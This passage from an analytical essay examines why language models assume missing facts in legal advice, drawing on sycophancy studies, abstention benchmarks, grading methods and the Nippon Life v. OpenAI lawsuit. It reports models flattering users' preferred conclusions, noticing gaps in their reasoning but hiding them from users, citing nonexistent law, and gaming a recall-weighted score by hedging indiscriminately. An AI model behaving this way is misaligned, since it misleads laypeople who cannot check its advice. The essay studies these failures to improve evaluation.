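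That extension goes slightly beyond the theory. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone, and they acknowledge that this leaves out hidden context, as when a user asks about "phones" and means landlines. The company's true record is also hidden context. But a grader who knows the law can still tell that the answer lacks support, because the prompt shows that the employer never described its record. That grader could mark the sentence about consistent enforcement as an error even if it were true, while a grader who only compares the verdict with a key could not.

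### Ratings from people

Exam-style grading covers only part of a model's training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested an older suspicion about the rest, that people reward answers that agree with them. Its analysis of 15,000 comparisons is the one that *PARROT* reports. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

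In another experiment they used 266 common misconceptions to test the model that rated answers during Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. If the same holds for deferral, a bare "I can't tell" would usually score below a confident verdict, and a reply that explained which fact was missing and why it mattered would do better.

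Agreement is often the right response, but that analysis did not separate those cases from the rest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so for three datasets, including the one from which Sharma and colleagues drew their pairs. In that dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries.

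The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. It is therefore too broad to say that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that raters can have good reasons to reward agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, but a model trained on it can still learn to agree more generally. Legal questions may carry the same risk. Most employers who write that someone was late three times are correct, and a model that learns to accept what they state may also learn to accept what they only imply.

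They found two other sources of pressure. One is the instructions given to a language model when it does the rating in training. A small Llama model trained under instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained under instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. The other source arises after training, when a model is given a profile of the user. Across 14 models, placing this profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, the largest effect they measured.

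If raters prefer complete answers, that would explain gap-filling more directly than a preference for agreement, since a model can fill a gap without agreeing with anyone. The evidence for a preference for completeness is weaker, however. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, but it relies on earlier work and did not test this itself.

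### Premises in the question

Models may also fill in missing facts because they fail to correct a user's mistaken assumptions. Dahl and colleagues call this failure "contra-factual bias". For example, when asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, the 2023 models they tested often answered as if the dissent existed.

Some of those failures could be due to ignorance of the law, but lack of knowledge cannot explain a similar result from Sharma and colleagues. They gave models 15 famous poems under the wrong poets' names, using only poems that each model could attribute correctly when asked. The models still often analyzed the poem as the wrong poet's work without mentioning the mistake.

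Later tests suggest that newer models still have this problem. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer outright. False assumptions in the question were among the difficulties that remained even for the model with the best overall results. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general. *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these concepts much like real but rare ones. Models may therefore be most likely to accept a false premise about subjects they have learned least about. The paper mentions law as a field with many rare terms, where users lack the expertise to notice a mistake.

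Unlike a false premise, a missing fact gives the model no statement to correct. But questions often suggest the missing fact. An employer who writes "our written attendance policy allows dismissal after three late arrivals" implies that the company follows the policy as written. In *Lyons*, that would have been wrong, because a supervisor had told the employee to ignore part of the policy.

A model can get better at handling false premises without getting better at handling missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, through its training stages. Training on example answers and then on preference comparisons made the model defer more often when it should on most kinds of question. But when the context lacked a necessary detail, the model deferred less often than it had before these two stages, and the largest drop came during training on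 example answers.

### Examples in which the facts are already settled

Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the example answers included few questions with missing details, which could explain that drop. They suggest adding more such questions to the training data but did not retrain the model to test whether this would help.

Legal texts could have a similar effect. A published judgment usually sets out the facts that the court has found, or must assume at that stage, and then applies the law to them. Training data with thousands of judgments therefore contains many firm conclusions, but few examples of a lawyer asking a client for missing facts before answering, because those conversations are private. This explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes many client interviews, and compare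 how they handle incomplete questions.

Lou and Shin (2026) write in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that every legal benchmark they know of gives models facts that legal experts have already selected and put in order. High scores therefore measure how well a model reasons after a lawyer has done part of the work. But in a survey Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks reported that litigants without a lawyer often leave out material information or bury it in a long story.

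Their claim about benchmarks is a little too broad, since Afane and colleagues removed decisive facts from their Colorado cases on purpose. Their own experiment also doesn't test the main point, because they added typing errors and irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions but did not remove any facts. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell.

Test conventions can lead researchers to design a system that fills in missing facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Before deciding an appeal, a candidate has to check formal requirements, such as whether a representative attached a power of attorney. The exam's case descriptions sometimes omitted this information, so the researchers built their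 software to assume that the appeal met any requirement the description did not mention.

That is sensible in an exam, where the examiners normally include the facts that matter, but it would be dangerous in a real appeal with a missing document. Karp and colleagues handled the substance of the appeal more cautiously. Their system labeled an allegation "undecidable" if crucial facts were missing, to avoid treating an unproven claim as unfounded.

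*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained two small models for ten steps on a single mathematics problem with a missing premise. The models improved on seven benchmarks, although their internal ability to detect missing premises hardly changed. This suggests that they could already recognize a gap and that the training changed how they responded to it, so a lack of examples may not fully explain why models fill in missing facts.

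### Training for reasoning

Developers have trained many recent models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often by rewarding correct final answers to problems with known solutions. *AbstentionBench* is the best-known evidence that this training can make models worse at deferring, even though longer reasoning gives them more room to look for missing facts.

The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They cover six situations in which a model should defer instead of giving a definite answer: nobody knows the answer, the question contains a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, an owner writes that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning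 its weight. For some mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each response deferred, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked. The main score measures how often a model defers when it should.

Reasoning training lowered deferral by 24% on average in a comparison of two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built on. The figure is often quoted, and Lou and Shin repeat it as a finding about reasoning training in general, but two pairs of models are too few to support that.

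Other results in the benchmark support this. Tülu 3 deferred less after a final training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Letting s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens of working instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its deferral did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The ordinary models were better at deferring than at answering, a difference that came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models were worse at deferring than at answering, even though their instructions warned that information might be missing. People did better than the reasoning models on the same kinds of questions, but the comparison favors people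 because the experiment asked them directly whether each question was answerable, while the models had to raise the problem themselves.

The working that these models write suggests that they can detect missing information and still fail to act on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing in about the first quarter of their working, then carried on. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection and deferral separately. The models they tested deferred on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. After extra training on such questions, one of them, Qwen3, recognized the gap in 77.8% of cases but deferred in only 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem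 has no solution but do not tell the user.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, but the pattern fits the scoring argument from Kalai and colleagues. If training rewards only definite correct answers, a model gains nothing by stopping when it finds that a fact is missing. Changing the reward changes the behavior. Tsvilodub and colleagues raised deferral performance by 14.7% on average with a reward for working out early whether the question contained enough information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a small model for naming the missing information, and *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) penalizes unsupported assumptions directly. Successful retraining does not prove that the old reward caused the fault, because new training can override a behavior whatever its origin. The drop in Tülu 3 between one training stage and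 the next is stronger evidence of a cause.

None of these comparisons used legal questions. A mathematics problem with a deleted number has no answer, but a lawyer can usually say something useful about a dismissal even when half the facts are missing. A firm conclusion therefore looks less absurd in the legal case and may be harder to discourage through training.

### A convincing style

If a model mentions a gap in the facts while reasoning but omits it from its answer, a user who reads only the answer won't know about it. The answer is usually fluent and well organized, and the Polish exam shows how much that can mislead even specialists.

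In the written part, each model drafted a judgment for a case it had not seen, under the same time limit as human candidates. Unlike those candidates, the models could search a database of statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, and the pass mark was 50. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the criteria and a correct legal analysis for comparison.

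| Model | Legal provisions (out of 30): examiners / GPT-4o | Style and language (out of 10): examiners / GPT-4o | Total (out of 100): examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a smaller Polish model) | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

All three models failed and scored zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong points. Yet Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4o's grading did not get beyond this first impression. It gave the three judgments almost the same total, although the examiners' scores for the best and the worst differed by 29 points.

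This was one case and one panel, and the models date from 2025. Most of the errors were errors of law, which the examiners could find by checking the statute. They also caught some factual inventions. Bielik made unsupported assumptions about the number of participants, and GPT-4.1 discussed a problem that did not arise on the facts. The examiners could recognize these because they had the case description and knew what a proper judgment required.

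### Whether laypeople act on the advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about a legal problem have no expert to check the answer. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how willing such people are to act on the answers they get. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modeled on real posts in an online forum, and collected one answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

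Fifty people who did not know who had written each answer gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants gave ChatGPT 7.08 and the lawyers 6.82. Another 50 people saw the source of each answer and rated the two about equally, at 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the texts apart and did only slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time.

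The differences are small, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice. It is more worrying that people rated the answers highly when nobody, including Schneiders and colleagues, had checked whether either set was correct.

ChatGPT and the lawyer treat missing facts differently in some of the published answers. One user's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer wrote "I presume" that the ticket was really under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and made the rest of the advice depend on whether a traffic order covered that road. Another user's metal fence had been rejected by a council. ChatGPT assumed the council had the authority to do this and advised the user to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no permission,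 unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park.

The study cannot show whether readers rated the lawyers' answers lower because they were conditional, since ChatGPT's answer to a question about a tenant's dog was conditional too. The answers also differed in length, averaging 170 words for the lawyers and 124 for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's were harder to read by a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while models often appear overconfident. Testing whether expressed uncertainty changes what readers do would require showing them the same advice with and without its conditions.

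A lower rating for willingness to act would not necessarily be a bad sign in such an experiment. Someone who reads that a fence is lawful unless the house is listed should be less ready to start building until they have checked whether it is. Willingness to act is a poor measure of good advice when a decisive fact is missing, and training a model to maximize it would teach the model to leave out such conditions.

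### Why an assumed fact is harder to spot than a false citation

A suspicious reader can check a false citation by searching for its case name, and usually a date or page number, to see whether the case turns up. The search requires almost no legal knowledge, and a judge or an opponent can do it as easily as the user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on invented cases in a claim against an airline, and the court rebuked the lawyer for wasting its time.

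No database shows whether a particular company enforced its attendance policy evenly. To notice that an answer assumes it did, a reader has to know that uneven enforcement can matter, then check the original message and see that it does not mention enforcement. Nothing in the answer prompts the reader to check, and if the assumption is unstated, neither text mentions how the policy was enforced.

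The person who asked the question is often the least likely to notice that a fact is missing. An employer who knew that the treatment of other late employees could decide the case would probably have mentioned it. Because the employer didn't know this, they left the fact out of the message and won't notice that it is missing from the answer. Lou and Shin similarly argue that people without lawyers ask the questions most likely to produce errors and are the least able to detect them.

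The assumed fact may also match what the user already believes. Most employers think they treat their staff consistently, so "since you apply the policy to everyone in the same way" can read like a sign that the model has understood the company. A careful employer might then look up every authority in the answer, find that they are all real, and trust the conclusion more.

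## Testing whether a model recognises which facts are missing

A test question that contains every relevant fact cannot show whether a model would notice a missing one. To test this, a researcher can take a question with enough facts for a firm answer, delete one, and give the model both versions. The model should reach a conclusion on the complete version and respond to the incomplete one with a conditional answer or a deferral that names the missing fact.

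### Building a pair of questions

The packer's case needs more facts before it can serve as a complete question. An invented version might read:

> Our tile factory in Georgia has 80 employees. One of our packers has been late three times this quarter because she overslept. Our written policy allows dismissal after three late arrivals in a quarter, without a warning. In the past two years seven other employees, of different races, sexes and ages, reached that limit under the same supervisor, and we dismissed all of them. She has no contract, has never made a complaint, and has no medical or family reason for being late. Her lateness is our only reason for dismissing her. May we let her go?

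A lawyer could answer yes with reasonable confidence. To make the answer uncertain, the test's author has to delete both the sentence about the seven other employees and the employer's statement that lateness is the only reason. If the author deletes only the first, a reader who accepts the employer's statement has still ruled out discrimination.

Lawyers can then check whether the deleted fact is material by changing it. The fact is material if they would advise the employer differently had it kept three employees of another race with the same record and supervisor. Deleting "she has no contract" would probably fail this check, because a lawyer could still rely on the presumption of at-will employment.

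*PROSE* took similar precautions with Chinese criminal cases. It removed wording that gave away the outcome before altering any facts. Software then checked the new versions for factual and legal errors, and annotators trained in criminal law inspected a sample.

An incomplete question is usually shorter than a complete one, so a model could learn to defer whenever a description contains little detail. To test for this, *PROSE* also includes a set of cases that lose only non-essential information and keep enough to support the charge. A similar version of the factory question could leave out the tiles and the number of employees. A model that defers on that version is not responding to a missing material fact.

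The correct answer to an incomplete case in *PROSE* is that the charge is not established, because criminal law resolves doubt in favor of the accused. The employer's question has no such default before a dispute reaches court, so a firm "no" would be as unsupported as a firm "yes".

Questions meant to be complete also need checking for missing facts. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) found that underspecified questions are common in widely used question sets, and that many apparent mistakes by models disappeared once the researchers rewrote the questions. If the factory question accidentally left out the state, the test would penalize a model for sensibly asking about it.

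Lawyers will sometimes disagree about whether a question is complete. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) found a similar difficulty outside law when it tested a method in which a model proposes what might be missing and then verifies the proposal. The method improved judgments of sufficiency by 5 to 7 points on one set of multi-step reasoning questions, but a simple rating worked much better on two other sets. The paper attributes the method's failure on those two sets largely to the subjective definition of "sufficient".

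*Thomson*, a technical report on a family of models from Thomson Reuters, describes a way to reduce such disagreement. Specialists in the relevant area first independently label a small batch of deliberately difficult questions. They discuss their differences, revise the instructions, and only then label the rest. They review disputed questions again, and a neutral expert decides any they still disagree on.

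### A legal test with both versions

*InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to legal advice. Practicing attorneys annotated its 202 questions, which come from six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. There are 58 base queries and 144 variants of them that lack material information.

Vincent and colleagues sort the missing information into eight categories and distinguish three structural types, which they call switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. The packer's case illustrates each type, though these examples are not from the benchmark and the terms could be read slightly differently.

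A switch is a fact that determines which of several rules applies, where those rules lead to different results. The state where the packer works is a switch, because Montana generally requires good cause for dismissal and Georgia does not. A gating fact determines whether an issue arises at all. The packer's length of employment is a gating fact, because federal family leave normally covers only people who have worked for the employer for at least a year. If she started four months ago, the question of whether that law protected her late arrivals would not normally arise.

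An unmet fatal prerequisite defeats a claim, however strong the rest of it is. Suppose the packer has lost her job and asks whether she can sue under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. She normally has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state. If she missed the deadline, her employer can usually have the claim dismissed, even if she has excellent evidence of bias.

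The type of missing fact affects how the model should reply. For a switch, it can describe both branches in a sentence or two. It should raise a fatal prerequisite first, because a long analysis of comparators is little use to someone whose deadline has passed, and someone whose deadline is next week needs to know immediately.

Vincent and colleagues tested ten frontier models. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of the missing elements. No model scored above 0.46 on F2, a measure that also penalises unnecessary requests. Some models hedged indiscriminately, while others made up the facts they needed and answered without saying so. No model both answered complete questions directly and, when a question was incomplete, identified the gaps and allowed for them.

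### What the F2 score rewards

Precision, *P*, is the share of the facts a model names as missing that really are missing. Recall, *R*, is the share of the missing facts that the model names. The F2 score combines them and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The weighting makes sense for legal advice, since an unnecessary question wastes a user's time but a missed fact can make the advice wrong. It also has a drawback. Suppose a question lacks four material facts, and two models reply to it:

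| Reply | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names five facts, two of them correctly | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.0 / 2.1 = 0.48 |
| Names twenty facts, including all four | 4/20 = 0.20 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56 |

The second model wins with a questionnaire in which 16 of the 20 questions are pointless. To see why, let *m* be the number of missing facts, *n* the number the model names and *c* the number it names correctly. Then *P* = *c*/*n* and *R* = *c*/*m*, and the formula simplifies to

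F2 = 5*c* / (4*m* + *n*).

Each unnecessary fact adds only 1 to the denominator, while each correct one adds 5 to the numerator. In this example, a model that finds all four missing facts could also name 23 unnecessary ones and still score above 0.46, the ceiling in the benchmark.

Indiscriminate hedging works less well when fewer facts are missing. If the question lacks only one fact, a model that names twenty facts as missing scores at most 5/24 (0.21), while a model that names only the right one scores 1. This is a good reason to delete one fact at a time in at least part of a test.

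However, the low scores on *InsufficiencyBench* are mainly due to models overlooking missing facts rather than asking unnecessary questions. The median recall was 0.44, and a model with that recall could not have scored more than 0.50 even if it had never named an unnecessary fact.

### The goat and the other incomplete questions

*Thomson* includes a test called Query Sufficiency, in which every question lacks between one and six elements. The question about the goat that injured two farmhands lacks the state whose law applies and the goat's owner. A reply with a question about only the state scores 0.56, as does a reply with questions about the state, the owner and eight irrelevant details.

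The test has 144 questions, and *InsufficiencyBench* has the same number of deficient variants. *Thomson* cites that benchmark as the source, and three of the benchmark's five authors also worked on *Thomson*. The questions are therefore probably the same, though the two descriptions don't match perfectly. *Thomson* lists seven areas of law, while *InsufficiencyBench* lists six, and the question counts *Thomson* gives for those seven areas add up to 135 rather than 144.

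The 12 models in the *Thomson* comparison scored between 47.4 and 59.4 out of 100, all above the earlier high of 0.46 (46 out of 100). Newer models, different instructions or a different grader could explain the difference, so combining the two sets of scores in one ranking would be unwise.

| Model | Query Sufficiency score (F2 × 100) |
|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 59.4 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 57.9 |
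| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (the starting point for Thomson-1.0-Small) | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (the starting point for Thomson-1.0-Large) | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.4 |

Thomson Reuters built its two models by training existing ones further, and their scores on this test rose by 3.7 and 5.2 points. The models may have become better at spotting missing facts, or they may have learned to ask for more facts whatever the question contains. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations because the test has no complete questions. Reporting precision and recall separately would help, but it wouldn't show what the models do when nothing is missing.

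### What complete questions reveal

A Korean benchmark, *CALRK-Bench*, shows that testing models only on incomplete questions can be misleading. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) gave models a legal consultation question and some statutory provisions, then asked which further provision they needed. One of the four answer choices was always that they needed nothing more. In some of the 279 questions, which came from 22 consultations, the model received all the provisions it needed. In others it received only some of them, or only provisions that courts often cite in the same cases but that do not answer the question.

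The test is about missing law, whereas the packer's employer left out facts. It is also easier than noticing a gap unprompted, since the missing provision appears among the options. Still, it includes complete questions and reports the results for them separately:

| Model | All needed provisions supplied | Some supplied | None supplied | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% | 76.2% |
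| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 68.2% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 87.8% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 32.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 67.7% |

The ordinary version of Qwen3 had the best result when some provisions were missing, but it also asked for another provision in two-thirds of the questions where it already had everything. Much of its good result therefore came from a general tendency to ask for more provisions. Its overall accuracy largely hides this, because the figures imply that fewer than one question in five was complete.

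GPT-5, by contrast, became better at recognizing complete questions and worse at handling partly complete ones when it reasoned for longer. This is not a general rule, since Gemini 3 Flash barely changed between the same two settings. When a model answers an incomplete question wrongly, it may have treated the question as complete or chosen the wrong provision, and the accuracy figures do not separate these errors.

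Fact-checking research has found the same two errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes work by Joren and colleagues in which small models deferred or made mistakes even when they had enough information, while large models tended to answer when they had too little. A test with only incomplete questions would make the large models look worse and could miss that the small models defer too often.

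*PROSE* reports separately how often a model wrongly finds a charge established and how often it wrongly finds a charge not established. A remedy may appear to reduce the first error when it has only made the model less likely to find anyone guilty. Separate rates reveal that shift, but they do not show whether the model got both versions of the same case right.

*EvOrderBench* (2026) asks models which of two events in a video came first, based on a selection of frames. A model earns credit for a pair only if it gives the right order when the frames establish it and withholds an answer when they do not. The best open models put events in order almost as accurately as the closed ones but withheld an answer far less often when they should have.

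The same score would work for legal questions. A model would earn the point for the factory example only if it answered the complete question and identified the company's treatment of other employees as missing from the incomplete one. A model that always reached a conclusion or always deferred would score zero. A model that deferred at random on half of all questions would get the right combination in only about a quarter of the pairs, even if the grader did not require it to name the missing fact.

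Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If a model misunderstands Georgia employment law, it may fail every version of the factory question. *EvOrderBench* keeps related questions together when it estimates the uncertainty of its scores. A legal test should do the same, since 144 variants of 58 queries are not independent. On a test of that size, the 1.5-point gap between the two Thomson models is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

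### Lucky guesses

According to Lou and Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when prompts omitted information, models assumed values for the missing facts without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. This figure is for prompts in general, not legal questions. However, Yang and colleagues appear to have counted how often models correctly guessed a requirement that the user had not stated, which would make 41.1% closer to a success rate than an error rate.

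A grader that checks only the verdict would reward a correct guess, so the grader has to check whether the reply identified the missing fact.

Lou and Shin report that the same study found incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results after a change to the model or the prompt, and accuracy sometimes fell by as much as 20 percentage points. A company that relies on a model to guess well may therefore get worse guesses after an update, so it should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

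### How artificial deletions differ from real omissions

When a lawyer writes a complete question and then deletes a fact, the remaining text is still clear and well ordered, unlike most real messages. In a controlled experiment that Lou and Shin describe, Toy-Cronin and colleagues had laypeople and lawyers draft claims from the same facts in a mock online court. The laypeople reported legally relevant details less effectively and sometimes included them without any clear purpose. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's drafts lower overall, although there were exceptions in both groups.

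That experiment suggests a more realistic way to build a test. Researchers could give laypeople a full set of facts and ask them to write to a chatbot for advice. The researchers would know what each person had left out, and could use a lawyer's complete version of the same facts as the control. This would cost more than deleting sentences, but it would show which facts people omit without being told to.

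*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that when Atanasova and colleagues removed information from evidence, how well models detected the gap depended on what was removed. A model that reliably asks which state the user lives in may never ask how an employer treated other workers. An average over both kinds of question would hide this difference, so a test should report results for each type of missing fact.

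A test also cannot show how often models give unsupported advice in practice, because its mix of complete and incomplete questions is artificial. A model might wrongly answer 20% of incomplete questions and wrongly defer on 20% of complete ones. If 900 of 1,000 real questions are incomplete, it will give 180 unsupported answers and defer needlessly 20 times. If only 100 are incomplete, it will give 20 unsupported answers and defer needlessly 180 times. Developers need to know what share of their users' questions are incomplete before they decide which error to reduce first.

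### Grading replies with another model

Lawyers' time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. For Query Sufficiency, Qwen3-235B read each reply and listed the missing elements that the reply had identified. A reply could identify an element by naming it, asking about it or making the answer conditional on it. The grader also listed the unnecessary elements that the reply had raised.

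An itemized list like this is probably more reliable than a single overall mark. On a different test in *Thomson*, which used questions about supplied legal documents, scores from a grader that checked separate criteria had a correlation of 0.78 with four legal experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for a grader that gave one overall mark. A model drafted the criteria from lawyers' reference answers, and experts who audited them found that about 12% needed revision. These results support the general method, but they don't show how accurately a model can tell whether a reply points out a missing fact.

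Some replies are hard even for a person to classify. "Employment law varies by state" mentions the right subject but doesn't make clear that the answer depends on the employer's location. "Assuming you are in Georgia" shows that the location is missing but also assumes one. "Many factors could affect this, so consult a lawyer" identifies no missing facts, but a lenient grader might credit it with identifying all of them.

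Researchers can test a grader on replies they have written themselves. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) did this with six prompts and three handwritten answers to each. The best kind of answer gave the advice that the available authority supported, stated the condition on which it depended and asked for missing facts where necessary. Another kind avoided unsupported claims but also left out procedural information that was safe to give. A grader that cannot distinguish between these two kinds will reward answers for withholding useful information.

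A grader may also be biased toward models related to it. Thomson Reuters built its models from Qwen models, and the grader is also a Qwen model. The scores show no obvious bias, since Qwen3.5-397B scored below Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second grader from another developer, with lawyers checking a sample of its decisions, would be a better safeguard than that comparison.

Even a perfectly accurate grader depends on the lawyers' list of missing facts. If a model's output includes a question about whether a religious observance caused the packer's late arrivals, and the list omits that fact, the grader will count a good question as unnecessary. Lawyers should therefore review any facts in the models' outputs that are not on the list, add the material ones and score every model again.

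## Testing whether the user's preferred answer changes the conclusion

Deleting a fact shows whether a model responds to the facts, but not whether it also responds to what the user hopes to hear. The second question is a large part of the dispute in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a settled insurance claim.

According to the complaint in Nippon Life (2026), the insurer began paying Graciela Dela Torre disability benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up every claim related to the policy, and the court dismissed her case *with prejudice*, which means she could not bring it again.

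A year later she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He rejected that in a letter, pointing to the release and the closed case. She gave the letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly replied that in the letter Probst dismissed her perspective, deflected responsibility and tried to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case. According to the insurer, ChatGPT drafted the motion.

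The motion relied on Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court set aside a final judgment on certain grounds. Its arguments were that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she learned some of the terms only later. Those facts could matter if true, but it is unclear from the complaint whether she told ChatGPT about them or ChatGPT supplied them. The first argument was also legally flawed, because the cited part of the rule covers misconduct by an opposing party, not by one's own lawyer. The court denied the motion in February 2025 and held that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

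Nippon Life counts 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in that case. Dela Torre added the insurer to a second lawsuit in March 2025, where it counts 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them, and that one cites a federal decision that does not exist.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million (Stanford Law School, *Designed to Cross*), accusing it of interfering with the settlement, abetting abuse of the courts and practicing law without a license. By May 20 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suit (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). OpenAI argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the quality of her arguments was a matter for her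 and the judge (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). It also denies that ChatGPT can have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life answers that a company is responsible for its own tool. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish summarized both sides' arguments in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish also cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

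One conversation, with no neutral user for comparison, cannot establish that ChatGPT agreed with the user about the letter because of the conclusion she wanted. The flawed motion is also what a system with a poor grasp of Rule 60(b) would write. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* nevertheless treats the conversation as a clear case of sycophancy. It divides such conversations into four stages: the system explains the law in light of the user's facts, applies it to her case, changes its assessment because of the conclusion she wants, and recommends action or drafts a document. It places ChatGPT's agreement about the letter in the third stage. A ruling may not settle whether ChatGPT was sycophantic, since drafting the motion could count as unlicensed practice even if it was not.

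### Changing the hope and then the fact

*Designed to Agree* proposes giving a model the same facts and the same neutral task twice, such as assessing the lawyer's letter, with a hint in only one version that the user hopes the letter is wrong. The tester compares the conclusions, confidence, authorities cited, treatment of unfavorable law and recommended action. The tester then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the release was signed, and checks whether the answer changes. The post reports no results from this test.

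Dela Torre's own case would be awkward material. Even if she had never signed the release, the dismissal with prejudice would still block a new suit over the same benefits until a court set it aside. A model that gave the same answer with and without the signature might therefore be right. An invented case without an earlier lawsuit avoids the problem:

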